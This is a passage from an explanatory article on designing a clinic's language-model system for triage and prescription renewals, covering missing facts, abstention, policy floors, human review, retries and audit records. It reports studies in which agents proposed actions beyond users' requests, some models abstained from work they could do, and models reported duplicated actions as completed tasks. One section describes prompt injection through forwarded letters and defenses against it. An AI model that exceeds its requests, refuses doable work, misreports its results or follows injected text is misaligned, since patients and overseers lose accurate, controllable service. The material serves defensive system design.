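|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Model with the selected guideline in its prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
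| Full system | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Giving the model the right guideline accounts for 43 of the 48 percentage points between the first row and the last. Answering the questions separately and applying the fixed rule added the other 5. As with the anemia protocol, a model can't be expected to produce the exact thresholds of a standard it hasn't been given. The levels are also finely divided. When the model alone chose between five broad bands of urgency instead, its accuracy rose to 67%.

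For a service where only accuracy matters, a 5-point gain may not justify the added complexity. But the full system also gives every question an answer that a reviewer can check line by line.

The system also fails in a way that software can detect. In nine cases the model answered "false" to every question, so the system returned no level of care. The researchers counted these results as not urgent enough, and they make up more than a third of that column. A live service could pass such cases straight to a nurse.

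The team also ran 50 of the scenarios ten times each and compared the results by band of urgency. The full system was right on all ten runs for 47 scenarios and wrong on all ten for none. In the other three, the result varied because the model's output varied between runs. The model alone was right every time for 28 scenarios and wrong every time for 12, and running it several times and taking a vote would not correct those 12.

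#### Notes written to fit the guidelines

The people who wrote the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, and designed each one to test one question in one guideline. A language model wrote the first drafts, nurse editors revised them, and five expert triage nurses validated them. A note written this way is likely to contain exactly the facts needed to answer the question. The guideline also determines which answer counts as correct. The 95% therefore measures how faithfully the system follows the guidelines when the notes suit them, not how well patients would do.

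Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Their company is also a software development partner of the guidelines' owner. On the 50 scenarios they made public, the nurses chose the correct level 94.4% of the time and the system 98%. The system's score reflects just one mistake in 50 scenarios, so the comparison can't show that the system is better than a nurse.

The researchers then tested the system on case descriptions from two earlier studies. On 43 descriptions from an evaluation of GPT-3, accuracy was 41%, and in more than half of the errors the system gave no level of care. On 37 descriptions from a 2015 study of online symptom checkers, accuracy was 58%, and in most of the errors the system gave the wrong level of care.

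Clinical experts judged that these descriptions had too little detail, and that a nurse would have needed to ask the patient for more information to reach a decision under the guidelines. This explanation fits much of the evidence. The system treats anything a note doesn't mention as absent, so missing details should push it towards "false" answers and too little urgency. It did underestimate urgency more often than it overestimated it, by 34% to 25% on the GPT-3 cases and 29% to 13% on the symptom-checker cases.

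Missing details are a much weaker explanation for the cases that came out too urgent, because an unmentioned symptom can't normally produce a "true", although an unmentioned exception can. Some of the difference may come from matching the guidelines' levels of care to the cruder scales used in the other studies. The paper gives no score for the model alone on these cases, so it isn't clear whether the guidelines helped or hurt.

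Real calls will differ from both sets. Callers don't phrase their problems to suit a guideline, but a nurse can ask them for more information, which isn't possible when the input is a paragraph from an old study.

### Findings that nobody mentioned

Under the *closed-world assumption*, every unmentioned fact is treated as false. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) compares this with two alternatives. Under the open-world assumption, an unmentioned fact is unknown. Under the locally closed version, it is false only if the source is supposed to be complete for that kind of fact.

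The local version suits the clinic best. The clinic's prescription list should contain every medicine it has prescribed, so if lisinopril isn't on the list, the clinic hasn't prescribed it. The patient's message isn't a complete list of symptoms, so if it doesn't mention dizziness, dizziness stays "not stated".

Models often get this distinction wrong. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models the same facts three times, each time stating which of the three rules to apply. In scenarios where the rule changed the answer, Llama 4 Maverick got all three versions right 99.31% of the time, while the other five models did so between 18% and 78% of the time. They did worst on the locally closed rule, often answering "unknown" when a complete source had already settled the matter. In a variant of the test where the models had to approve, deny or ask for more information, three of the better ones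 asked in 21–23% of the cases they should have denied.

The clinic's team can write down once which sources are complete, and software can apply that rule every time, so the clinic doesn't have to rely on the model for this.

#### Asking only when the answer matters

Once the system can record "unknown", it needs a rule for when to ask about the missing finding. Asking about every gap would annoy patients and clinicians. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, leaves that decision to code. The model reads a note and marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. The code then works out the lowest and highest scores the patient could have.

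The HEART score, for example, estimates risk in patients with chest pain. A total of 0–3 is low risk, 4–6 is moderate and 7 or more is high. If the findings in a patient's note add up to 2 points but the note doesn't include troponin, a blood marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points, the total could be from 2 to 4. That could mean low or moderate risk, so the system requests the troponin result. If the other findings added up to 0, the total would be at most 2 and the risk would be low whatever the troponin result, so the system wouldn't request it.

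Vera Zúñiga tested this on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes, and a simulated clinician answered the questions. In the last row of the table, a much larger model handled the whole case by itself.

| Treatment of unmentioned findings | Correct risk category | Questions per case | Category too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume they are normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
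| Ask about all of them | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Leave everything to Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Assuming that anything missing from a note was normal put about one patient in twelve into too low a category. The exact figure depends on the test cases, which Vera Zúñiga chose so that half of the notes lacked a decisive fact. The notes were also written by a model from the same family as Haiku, which probably made them easier for Haiku to read.

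The large model was as accurate as the code, though 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the large model's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the code. It also committed to an answer too early in 2.7% of cases, which the code never did. With untidy notes, the large model scored 99.8% and the code 98.6%. Since the code was not always more accurate, the strongest case for using it here is that it avoids premature answers and works with a small model.

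Gaps like these are common in real documents. Among 584 published case reports, only 52% stated enough facts to determine the risk category. For the HEART score, the share was 13%. Case reports differ from everyday notes, but a patient's two-line message will usually contain even less information.

The same method works for the lisinopril procedure. Suppose a patient writes only "more lisinopril please", the last blood pressure reading was 128 and a recent kidney test was normal. The system should ask about dizziness, because the answer determines whether the nurse calls or the prescription is renewed. It doesn't need to ask how many tablets are left, because the number wouldn't change the result. If the last reading had been 95, it wouldn't need to ask anything, since the nurse would call today regardless. A short program can find which questions are needed by trying every possible value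 of the missing fields in the decision table.

#### Models that have to notice the gap themselves

Without such code, the model must detect missing inputs itself. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tested this with clinical scores and found that models sometimes answered when the facts didn't settle the result, and sometimes declined to answer even though the facts were sufficient. They tended to fill in a missing value with a plausible one instead of considering all the possible values, even though they could explain the scoring rules correctly. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers cut patient histories down to 20% of their content. The share of cases in which a model recognized that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

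Some newer models are better at asking for missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) contains 1,362 reports of patient safety incidents with a fact missing. The Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models asked about one question per report, as the task required. Models specially trained for medicine almost never asked questions. Llama 3.1 8B asked four or more questions about most reports but rarely asked about the missing fact.

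Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of ALLMTS with an "unknown" answer that leads to a question for the caller or passes the case to a nurse. This would directly address the weakness the outside cases exposed, but the team hasn't yet reported results.

### When nothing on the list fits

A request can also be clear but have no suitable procedure. *T-Lens* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a small model, Gemma 3 4B, was asked for the area of a triangle when the only tool available was a body-mass-index calculator. The model used the calculator anyway and entered the triangle's height as a person's height.

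Both triage systems can abstain. ALLMTS can return "none" instead of a title, and TriageMD can return "no flowchart available" and then advise the patient to seek medical attention. Neither paper measures how well this works for complaints that its library doesn't cover, because every test case had a correct guideline or flowchart.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if none of the options was right and said that a wrong choice would lose a point. The models still picked a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 20.7% and GPT-5 in 11.6%.

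Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this. Kim and Jung also did a separate analysis of the questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was available. When that option was missing, the models still chose a wrong one 8.6% to 45.5% of the time.

The prompt's wording made a big difference. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option for 31.2% of the questions it could solve when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, but the rate fell to 9.1% when the prompt also warned that the list might contain no correct answer. Raising the penalty from one point to two changed almost nothing. For the clinic, a plain sentence such as "the list may not contain a suitable procedure" is likely to help more than a stern warning about the consequences of a mistake.

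Messages that nearly match a procedure are difficult to reject. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. The models chose "none of the above" almost every time when the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, but their performance dropped sharply when the wrong options were plausible. A clinic's model will probably reject a message about parking easily. The question about fasting is harder because it mentions lisinopril and closely resembles a renewal request.

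Tests with software tools are closer to choosing a procedure. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built a benchmark where a model must use a tool, ask a follow-up question or respond that no tool can help. They found that leading models had a lot of room for improvement. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models had only irrelevant tools available. The top models used none of them 80.2% of the time on average, while error rates among open models reached 37.5%.

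*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of tasks. The model should act in one version, but decline or ask in the other, which has a single change such as a missing tool or detail. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so it can't score well by always acting or always refusing. When the tools were insufficient, the 17 models got an average of 67% of pairs right, and the best reached 96.7%. When a necessary value was missing, the best reached only 69.4%. Models seem to detect a missing procedure more easily than a missing value, which is another reason to let code keep track of the values.

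A newer or more capable model may not be better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason improved their answers but made them worse at declining unanswerable questions. On incomplete medical cases, some models hardly ever abstained. In *AgentAbstain*, later Claude and Gemini models abstained better than earlier ones, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at completing tasks and worse at declining them. The leading models of late 2026 came out after most of these tests, so a clinic that switches to one of them should test abstention again.

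#### Abstaining too often

Adding "none" or "unknown" to a list also gives the model an easy way to avoid work it could do. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and ran them again without that option. The models now got about 66% right, where guessing would have given 50%. If they knew the answer to a share *k* of these questions and guessed the rest, then

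$$k+0.5\,(1-k)=0.66$$

which makes *k* about 0.32. On that assumption, roughly a third of the abstentions were unnecessary.

TriageMD made the same kind of mistake. A 75-year-old man wrote that he coughed a lot after eating and thought he was inhaling his food. The system returned "no flowchart available", although its library had one for difficulty swallowing. He would have been told to seek medical attention, which is safe enough, but a nurse would have had to do work the flowchart could have done.

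The clinic can measure both errors with its own pairs of questions, each with one question that a procedure covers and one that none does. It could pair the fasting question with one about what to do after a missed dose, if the library has a procedure for missed doses. A model that sends both questions to a nurse is too cautious, and one that finds a procedure for both is inventing a match. Old messages that nurses handled without any procedure are a good source of uncovered questions.

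## Checking the choice before it takes effect

After the model has filled in the fields and the system has picked a procedure, the clinic can add six checks that can stop the software before it acts. The automatic checks run first because they take a fraction of a second, while the others need a patient's or nurse's attention, which is scarce.

| Check | What it compares | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
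|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and range | Each value with its permitted values | A pressure of 1,280 | 182 typed for 128 |
| Record | The request with the patient's chart | Renewal of a medicine the patient doesn't take | A symptom the model left out |
| Preconditions | The chart with the procedure's conditions | Renewal after an abnormal kidney test | A wrong procedure whose conditions happen to hold |
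| Policy floor | The proposed level of caution with the required one | "Dizzy" in a message treated as routine | A danger that no rule mentions |
| Read-back | The request with what the user meant | The wrong pharmacy | A mistake the user doesn't notice |
| Approval | The whole case with a professional's judgment | A technically valid but unwise renewal | A mistake that looks reasonable |

If the patient corrects a field during the read-back, the software has to run the automatic checks again. It should also apply the minimum level of caution after any step that could lower the level, or that step could override the minimum.

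### Why code should compare the facts

A team that skips the record and precondition checks and lets a capable model read the chart instead is relying on the model to combine facts from different places. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this by giving computer-operating agents 600 ordinary office tasks, such as booking a spa session for a client. In that task, one page gave the hot tub's temperature as 40°C and another showed that the client was 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, but neither page contained a warning.

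General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 confirmed the harmful choice in 71–92% of runs without reasoning and in 18–52% with it. They had nearly always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. One DeepSeek model wrote out the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80% of the runs where it went on to cause harm. When the user stated the conflict in a single sentence, the rate of harmful choices fell to 1–22%.

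The Claude and GPT models did much better, with harmful action rates of at most 3.6%. However, three of the five configurations completed only 24–66% of the harmless versions of the tasks, so their harmful action rates were low partly because they often didn't finish the work. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort had the best balance, with a harmful action rate of 3.6% and 84% of harmless tasks completed.

A program that compares 40 with 38 would block the booking every time, but only if the record stores the limit as a number. If the limit appears only in a doctor's letter, a model has to extract it and may miss it. The program also needs input that identifies whose limit to use, and it can't detect a booking under the wrong name.

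### The policy floor

For a policy floor, the clinic first puts its possible responses in order of caution. Level 1 might be to renew automatically, level 2 to have a member of staff decide today, and level 3 to have a nurse call today. If *m* is the level the model proposes and *f* is the level the rules require, then

$$\text{executed level}=\max(m,f)$$

If several rules apply, *f* is the highest level that any of them requires. If the model's output is invalid, the software uses *f*. The executed level therefore can't fall below *f*.

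| Part of the message | Model proposes | Rules require | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Been dizzy standing up" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "The room swims when I get out of bed" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| "No longer dizzy, thanks" | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the floor raises a level that the model set too low. In the second, the model flags a danger that a search for "dizzy" misses. The third is a false alarm, and the model can't cancel it because the floor only raises the level.

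*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) tested a floor on account setup for new employees, using 166 synthetic profiles that a contact-center company had supplied and judged realistic. For each profile, a model chose "standard", "enhanced" or "human approval required". Company policy required human approval for managers and contractors with high data access, who made up 43 of the profiles. The models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each, and their prompts didn't include this policy.

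| Method | Required approvals triggered | Unnecessary approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with floor | 43 of 43 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 with floor | 43 of 43 | 8 |

Recall, the share of required approvals that the system triggers, rose from 0 to 1.0 for Qwen2.5. Stability, the share of profiles that got the same level in all three runs, rose from 0.73 to 1.0.

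Without the floor, Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced" for all 43 sensitive profiles. In one explanation, it described the case as risky but recommended extra controls and not human approval. Its accuracy on whether a profile needed approval was still 74%, because most profiles didn't, so an organization that looked only at accuracy could have missed the failure.

#### How much follows by construction

The perfect recall follows from the formula. Pacella and colleagues took the floor and the correct answers from the same policy. Whenever the correct answer was human approval, the floor was already at the highest level, so the model's proposal made no difference. Replacing the model with a random choice would also have given a recall of 1.0. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as confirmation that the guarantee works, rather than as independent evidence of accuracy.

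Much of the gain in stability also follows from the rules, since the result for the 43 sensitive profiles could no longer vary. For the other 123, the result could still vary if a model sometimes proposed a level above the floor. This seems to have been rare with Qwen2.5, so the rules were in effect making the decision. In one run, the floor raised the model's proposal for 143 of the 166 profiles, 43 of them to human approval and 100 from "standard" to "enhanced".

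Qwen2.5's failure on its own doesn't follow from the formula, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt asked for caution when data access was high without giving the company's threshold. A fairer test of whether the floor is necessary would put the policy in the prompt and use a stronger model.

The model added nothing to this decision that the study could measure. With the floor in place, the model could only make the outcome more cautious, and the answer key counted any extra human approval as a mistake. Llama 3.1 made eight such mistakes with the floor and ten without it, while the rules alone made none. The floor can't remove unnecessary approvals, so the difference must come from variation between runs. Pacella and colleagues agree that a rule would have been enough here. They used the decision as a stress test for systems that also leave less clear-cut decisions to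 a model.

The clinic has more reason to combine the two, as the message about the room swimming shows. To measure the benefit, nurses could label old messages without seeing the floor's rules. The clinic could then count the dangerous messages the model raised that the rules alone would have missed, and the needless calls the model caused.

Pacella and colleagues' guarantee also depends on correct inputs, so the clinic's floor searches the original message rather than the model's symptom field.

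### How a closed list limits malicious text

A message or attached document may contain text written to steer the model, an attack known as *prompt injection*. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes several defenses. In the simplest, the *action-selector pattern*, the model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list. The results of those actions never go back to the model, so text in a retrieved document can't influence what it does next.

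Restricting the system to a fixed library of procedures limits the damage even if an attack succeeds. If no procedure in a clinic's library starts a new medicine, text in a forwarded letter can't make the system prescribe one. The worst outcome is the most harmful procedure in the library, run with the most harmful inputs the checks allow.

Malicious text can still affect the model's choice of action and the input values. It might lead the model to pick the renewal procedure or enter "no" for dizziness, and the software would then renew the prescription, just as it would if the model had made an ordinary mistake. In one example, a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that every listed request is safe to carry out. A clinic can't assume that, because a renewal that is safe for one patient may harm another.

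Other measures reduce what an attacker can achieve through the choice and the values:

- **Restricted fields.** A field that accepts only "yes", "no" or "not stated" can't carry hidden instructions to a later model.
- **Restricted access.** The software takes the patient's identity from the login and opens only that patient's record, whatever the message asks for.
- **A separate reply step.** The system removes the original message before a model writes the reply, so the message can't influence the wording.
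- **Independent facts.** Text in a letter can't change a laboratory result. It also can't delete the word "dizzy" from the patient's own message, so the floor still applies.

A patient who wants the tablets regardless doesn't need to attack the system, because lying about the dizziness would work just as well. The clinic should therefore worry most about text written by other people, such as letters and web pages that a patient forwards without knowing what they contain.

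### Reading the request back

Before it renews the prescription, the system can show the patient what it is about to do:

> Renew lisinopril for 3 months and send it to Hill Street Pharmacy. You told us you are not dizzy when you stand up. Is this right?

Ordinary software should build this summary from the structured request. If a model wrote it, the summary might describe the patient's message correctly while the request's fields contained something else.

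Patients are well placed to catch input errors, such as a "no" that should have been "yes". Selection errors are harder for them to catch, because they don't know which procedures exist or when each one applies.

People also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond their requests (96 of 238). Most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which may have seemed helpful. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read their bank transactions.

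Reducing the number of questions didn't solve the problem. Another group of participants first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved 133 of the 199 extras they were asked about (67%). Patients checking their own words may be more careful, since the simulation had no real stakes and its participants were judging an assistant's ideas.

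People may stop reading approval prompts that are too frequent or too technical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with users' files. In 80 of them, the users had turned on automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command without explaining its effect on the files.

The clinic could ask for confirmation once, just before the action it can't reverse, and describe the result in everyday language. In a study of eight people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that users were content with fewer confirmations when an agent was accurate. Fewer confirmations are convenient, but users would also be less attentive when a rare error occurred.

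### Approval by a person

Professionals can draw on more knowledge when they check a proposal, but they are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Several recent studies have measured how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the US law school admission test and compared several ways of presenting a model's answer. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes six physicians revising notes that a model had drafted, including one that recorded a splint nobody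 had applied. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists looked for errors researchers had planted in 200 reports.

| Task | Mistakes caught or resisted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology, physician's first answer was right and the model's wrong | 64.6% | Chanda and colleagues |
| The same, when a source seemed to support the model | 34.8% | Chanda and colleagues |
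| Law school questions, best form of presentation | 47.5% | *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* |
| Invented splint in a discharge note | 5 of 6 physicians | *Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* |
| Planted errors in reports, senior radiologists | 89.3% | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* |
| Planted errors in reports, other radiologists and residents | 80.0% | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* |

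The tasks are too different for a strict ranking. Still, the radiologists only had to look for errors, while the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also had to decide whom to believe. A nurse who approves renewals all day is probably closer to the physicians' position.

The model still raised those physicians' accuracy overall, from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and the physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the model. Difficult questions may have made them more likely both to misread a source and to change their minds.

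#### Making review more effective

Showing reviewers the source text helps most when the text can settle the question. In Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues' *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court filings met a set of legal requirements. Those given a model's recommendations and quotations from the filings were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without help. The clinic can similarly show the nurse the patient's exact words beside each field, so the nurse can see that "nearly went over on Tuesday" doesn't match a "no" for near-falls.

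The nurse needs to see the whole message too, because omissions are as easy to overlook in a summary as in a drafted rule. According to *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools, human editing reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but simulation studies suggest that reviewers have more trouble with missing content.

Warnings about a specific case may work better than general explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's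 general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but because it saw both additions together, the effect of each is unknown.

The clinic could also have nurses decide before they see the system's proposal, so that they can compare it with their own judgment. They could still benefit from the model's advice. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* also summarizes, physicians' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

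Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but it isn't enough. Only the least experienced physician left the invented splint in the discharge note. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists reading mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions didn't come from a language model, and the radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

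Some published rates of automation bias look reassuring because of how researchers calculate them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using another kind of AI, reports a rate of about 7%. The pathologists abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, but those 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Advice corrected a mistake in only 29 assessments, so switching to the AI's answer introduced more errors than it fixed.

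When errors are rare, approving every request takes a lot of staff time for each error caught. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests still contain an error after the automatic checks. At one minute per request, a nurse would need almost 17 hours to review them all, and would stop 13 errors at a 65% catch rate or seven at 35%. Real nurses might catch fewer, because only 2% of these requests would contain errors, compared with half of the cases in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The clinic would probably make better use of a nurse's time by requiring approval only for requests that the floor has raised or on which the model has abstained.

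### A mistake that passes all six checks

Suppose a woman manages her husband's online account. Both are patients at the clinic and take lisinopril. She uses his account to write about her own tablets: "Only two lisinopril left, can you send more to the usual pharmacy? No problems standing up."

1. **Schema and range:** every field has a permitted value.
2. **Record:** the husband has an active prescription for lisinopril.
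3. **Preconditions:** his blood pressure and kidney test are normal.
4. **Policy floor:** the message contains no warning words.
5. **Read-back:** the system offers to renew lisinopril and send it to the usual pharmacy. That is what she wanted, so she agrees.
6. **Approval:** a nurse opens the husband's chart and finds nothing wrong.

The pharmacy then supplies tablets in his name and at his dose, which may be twice hers. Nobody looks at her kidney test, which was abnormal last week. Taking the identity from the login protects the clinic against malicious text, but here it means that every check uses his chart instead of hers.

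Models don't reliably detect when someone other than the account holder wrote a message. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test on messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. GPT-4 identified 76% of the messages written by a proxy, such as a parent.

Dates can cause the same kind of error. If a patient reports a home blood pressure reading from "4/5", the date could be April 5 or May 4. Both dates may fall within the permitted 12 months, but if the patient's dose changed in mid-April, only a reading from May would show how the new dose is working.

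A read-back that writes the month as a word and includes the patient's full name and date of birth would give the clinic a chance to catch both mistakes. Before the read-back, the system could ask "Who are these tablets for?" and require a typed name, since users can easily click "yes" without reading. It could also ask for the strength printed on the box and compare that with the prescription. This would expose the mix-up if the couple take different doses, but not if their boxes are the same.

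## Running the procedure and keeping a record

Once a request has passed the checks, the software has to make something happen in another system, such as a pharmacy's, and the connection can fail halfway. Engineers usually keep track of progress with a *state machine*, which lists the states a request can be in and the permitted moves between them. For the lisinopril renewal, it might look like this:

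| State | Next state | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | Sending the order | Staff member decides today |
| Sending the order | Order confirmed | Outcome unknown |
| Outcome unknown | Order confirmed | Staff member phones the pharmacy within the hour |
| Order confirmed | Patient told | Staff member tells the patient |

The software saves each new state before acting on it. If the server restarts during "sending the order", the saved state shows that the order may already have gone out. If the software saved the state only after sending, it would find the previous state, "checked", when it restarted and could send the order twice.

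Code should control these moves, even in systems where a model chooses some of the actions. Salesforce, a business software company, uses a bank transfer as an example in a design guide for its own product. The model can't call the transfer action until code has validated the accounts and the amount. The guide warns against letting the model set the variable that unlocks the action, because the safeguard would then depend on the model.

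The same guide describes two ways an action can be repeated by accident. Code that runs before the model's turn runs again after every tool call, so an order placed there could go out several times for one message. An action also stays available after it has run, so the model may call it again. Salesforce recommends setting a flag after the first use to stop the model from repeating the action. But if the server fails after sending the order and before setting the flag, the order could still be sent again.

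### A confirmation that goes missing

Suppose the patient who wrote "more lisinopril please" has answered that they aren't dizzy, and the clinic's software orders three months' supply.

| Time | Clinic's software | Pharmacy's system |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:00 | Sends the order | Puts it in a queue |
| 10:04:30 | Stops waiting for a reply | Order still in the queue |
| 10:04:35 | Looks up the patient's orders | Shows none |
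| 10:04:40 | Sends the order again | Accepts the second order |
| 10:05:30 | – | Accepts the first order |

The patient now has six months' supply, even though the software checked before sending the order again. The check would have worked if the pharmacy had accepted the first order and only the reply had gone missing, but it can't detect an order that is still on its way.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose the software always sends a missing order again within a time *T*, and a new order takes up to λ to show in a lookup. If the first order takes effect after a delay δ, and

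$$\delta > T+\lambda$$

then every lookup before the second attempt gives the same answer as if the first order had vanished. Software that always replaces lost orders will therefore also duplicate slow ones. Waiting helps only if the pharmacy guarantees a maximum delay, and few services publish one.

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, a unique identifier that the clinic's software creates before the first attempt and sends again with every retry. The pharmacy's system acts on each key only once. In the example, the order accepted at 10:05:30 would carry a key that had already been used, so it would have no effect.

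*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) sets out how a server should respond to a repeated key. If the server has finished the first request, it should send a reply consistent with that result. If it is still working, it should report a conflict, and the client can try again later. If the same key arrives with different contents, it should return an error. The document was still a draft in October 2026, but payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use these keys. A server may delete old keys, so the clinic's software should stop retrying and alert staff before the key expires.

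Li tested nine models on simulated business services in 25,930 runs, with faults such as lost replies and delayed requests. When only the confirmation went missing, the six strongest models duplicated an action in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. The rate was 56% when the first request was still in progress and 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

When every service accepted keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Of the retries of delayed requests, 432 reused the original key, and none of these caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from models that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Ordinary software can avoid both mistakes by creating one key per order and storing it.

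When delays varied widely, waiting was a poor substitute for keys that software attached automatically. Waiting up to an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs and took 50 minutes on average, while the automatic keys gave the right result in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half.

A key doesn't protect against a person sending the same request twice. If the patient gets worried and writes again that evening, the clinic's software will treat the message as a new request and create a new key. The renewal procedure therefore needs its own rule that checks for a recent order.

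### Stopping and undoing

If the pharmacy's system doesn't accept keys, the software should stop after an unclear result and ask a person to find out what happened. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 13% of actions they couldn't look up, compared with 28–31% of those they could look up but not protect with a key. They relied too heavily on lookups when they had them, but otherwise usually asked a human operator, who could see the true outcome.

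Stopping is safe only if someone finds out about it. VA OIG, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, investigated a new health record system that sent undeliverable orders to an "unknown queue" without alerting clinicians. MeriTalk reports that investigators counted more than 11,000 such orders between October 2020 and June 2021. A clinical review identified 149 cases of harm, two of them major, according to TechTarget's *OIG Report Finds Oracle Cerner VA EHR Has Put Patient Safety at Risk*. Each failure state in the clinic's table therefore has someone who must act, and "outcome unknown" also has a deadline.

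Some steps can't be reversed, only compensated for. A bank can refund a double charge, but Li still counts it as a duplicate because the customer had paid twice before the refund. The people who write a procedure should decide how to compensate for each step, since the right choice can depend on medical considerations. Rule 4 of the lisinopril procedure is to send seven tablets and book a blood test. If the pharmacy rejects the order, a programmer might cancel both, but the patient still needs the test. Steps that nobody can take back, such as telling the patient that the tablets are on their way, should come last.

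### What the record should contain

A model's own account of its work is a poor record. In 90% of the runs where Li's models had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed. The executing software should write the record instead, using the replies from other systems. It needs at least these entries, some of which the law may also require:

| Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
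|---|---|
| Original words | Whether the model read them correctly |
| Model version, settings and full prompt | Which other requests the same setup handled |
| Structured request | What the software acted on |
| Rejected alternatives | Why another rule or procedure didn't apply |
| Checks and their results | Whether any check failed or didn't run |
| Procedure version | Which approved rules were in force |
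| Data used | Whether the chart supported the action |
| Result, including retries | What happened, and how many times |
| Approvals | Who was responsible |

For the renewal with the missing confirmation, the record might look like this:

```
request:       R-5521, December 4, 2026
words:         "more lisinopril please"
asked:         "Do you feel dizzy when you stand up?"
answer:        "no, all fine"
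model:         version 3.2, temperature 0, prompt 14
fields:        asks_for = renewal; medicine = lisinopril
               dizzy = no (from "no, all fine")
               tablets_left = not stated
procedure:     lisinopril renewal 1.0, rule 3
rejected:      rule 1 (pressure not under 100)
               rule 2 (not dizzy)
               rule 4 (kidney test in date)
data:          pressure 128, November 2
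               kidney test normal, August 9
checks:        schema, record, preconditions, floor: passed
               read-back: patient confirmed, 10:03
order:         key R-5521-1
               10:04:00 sent, no reply
               10:04:40 sent again, accepted
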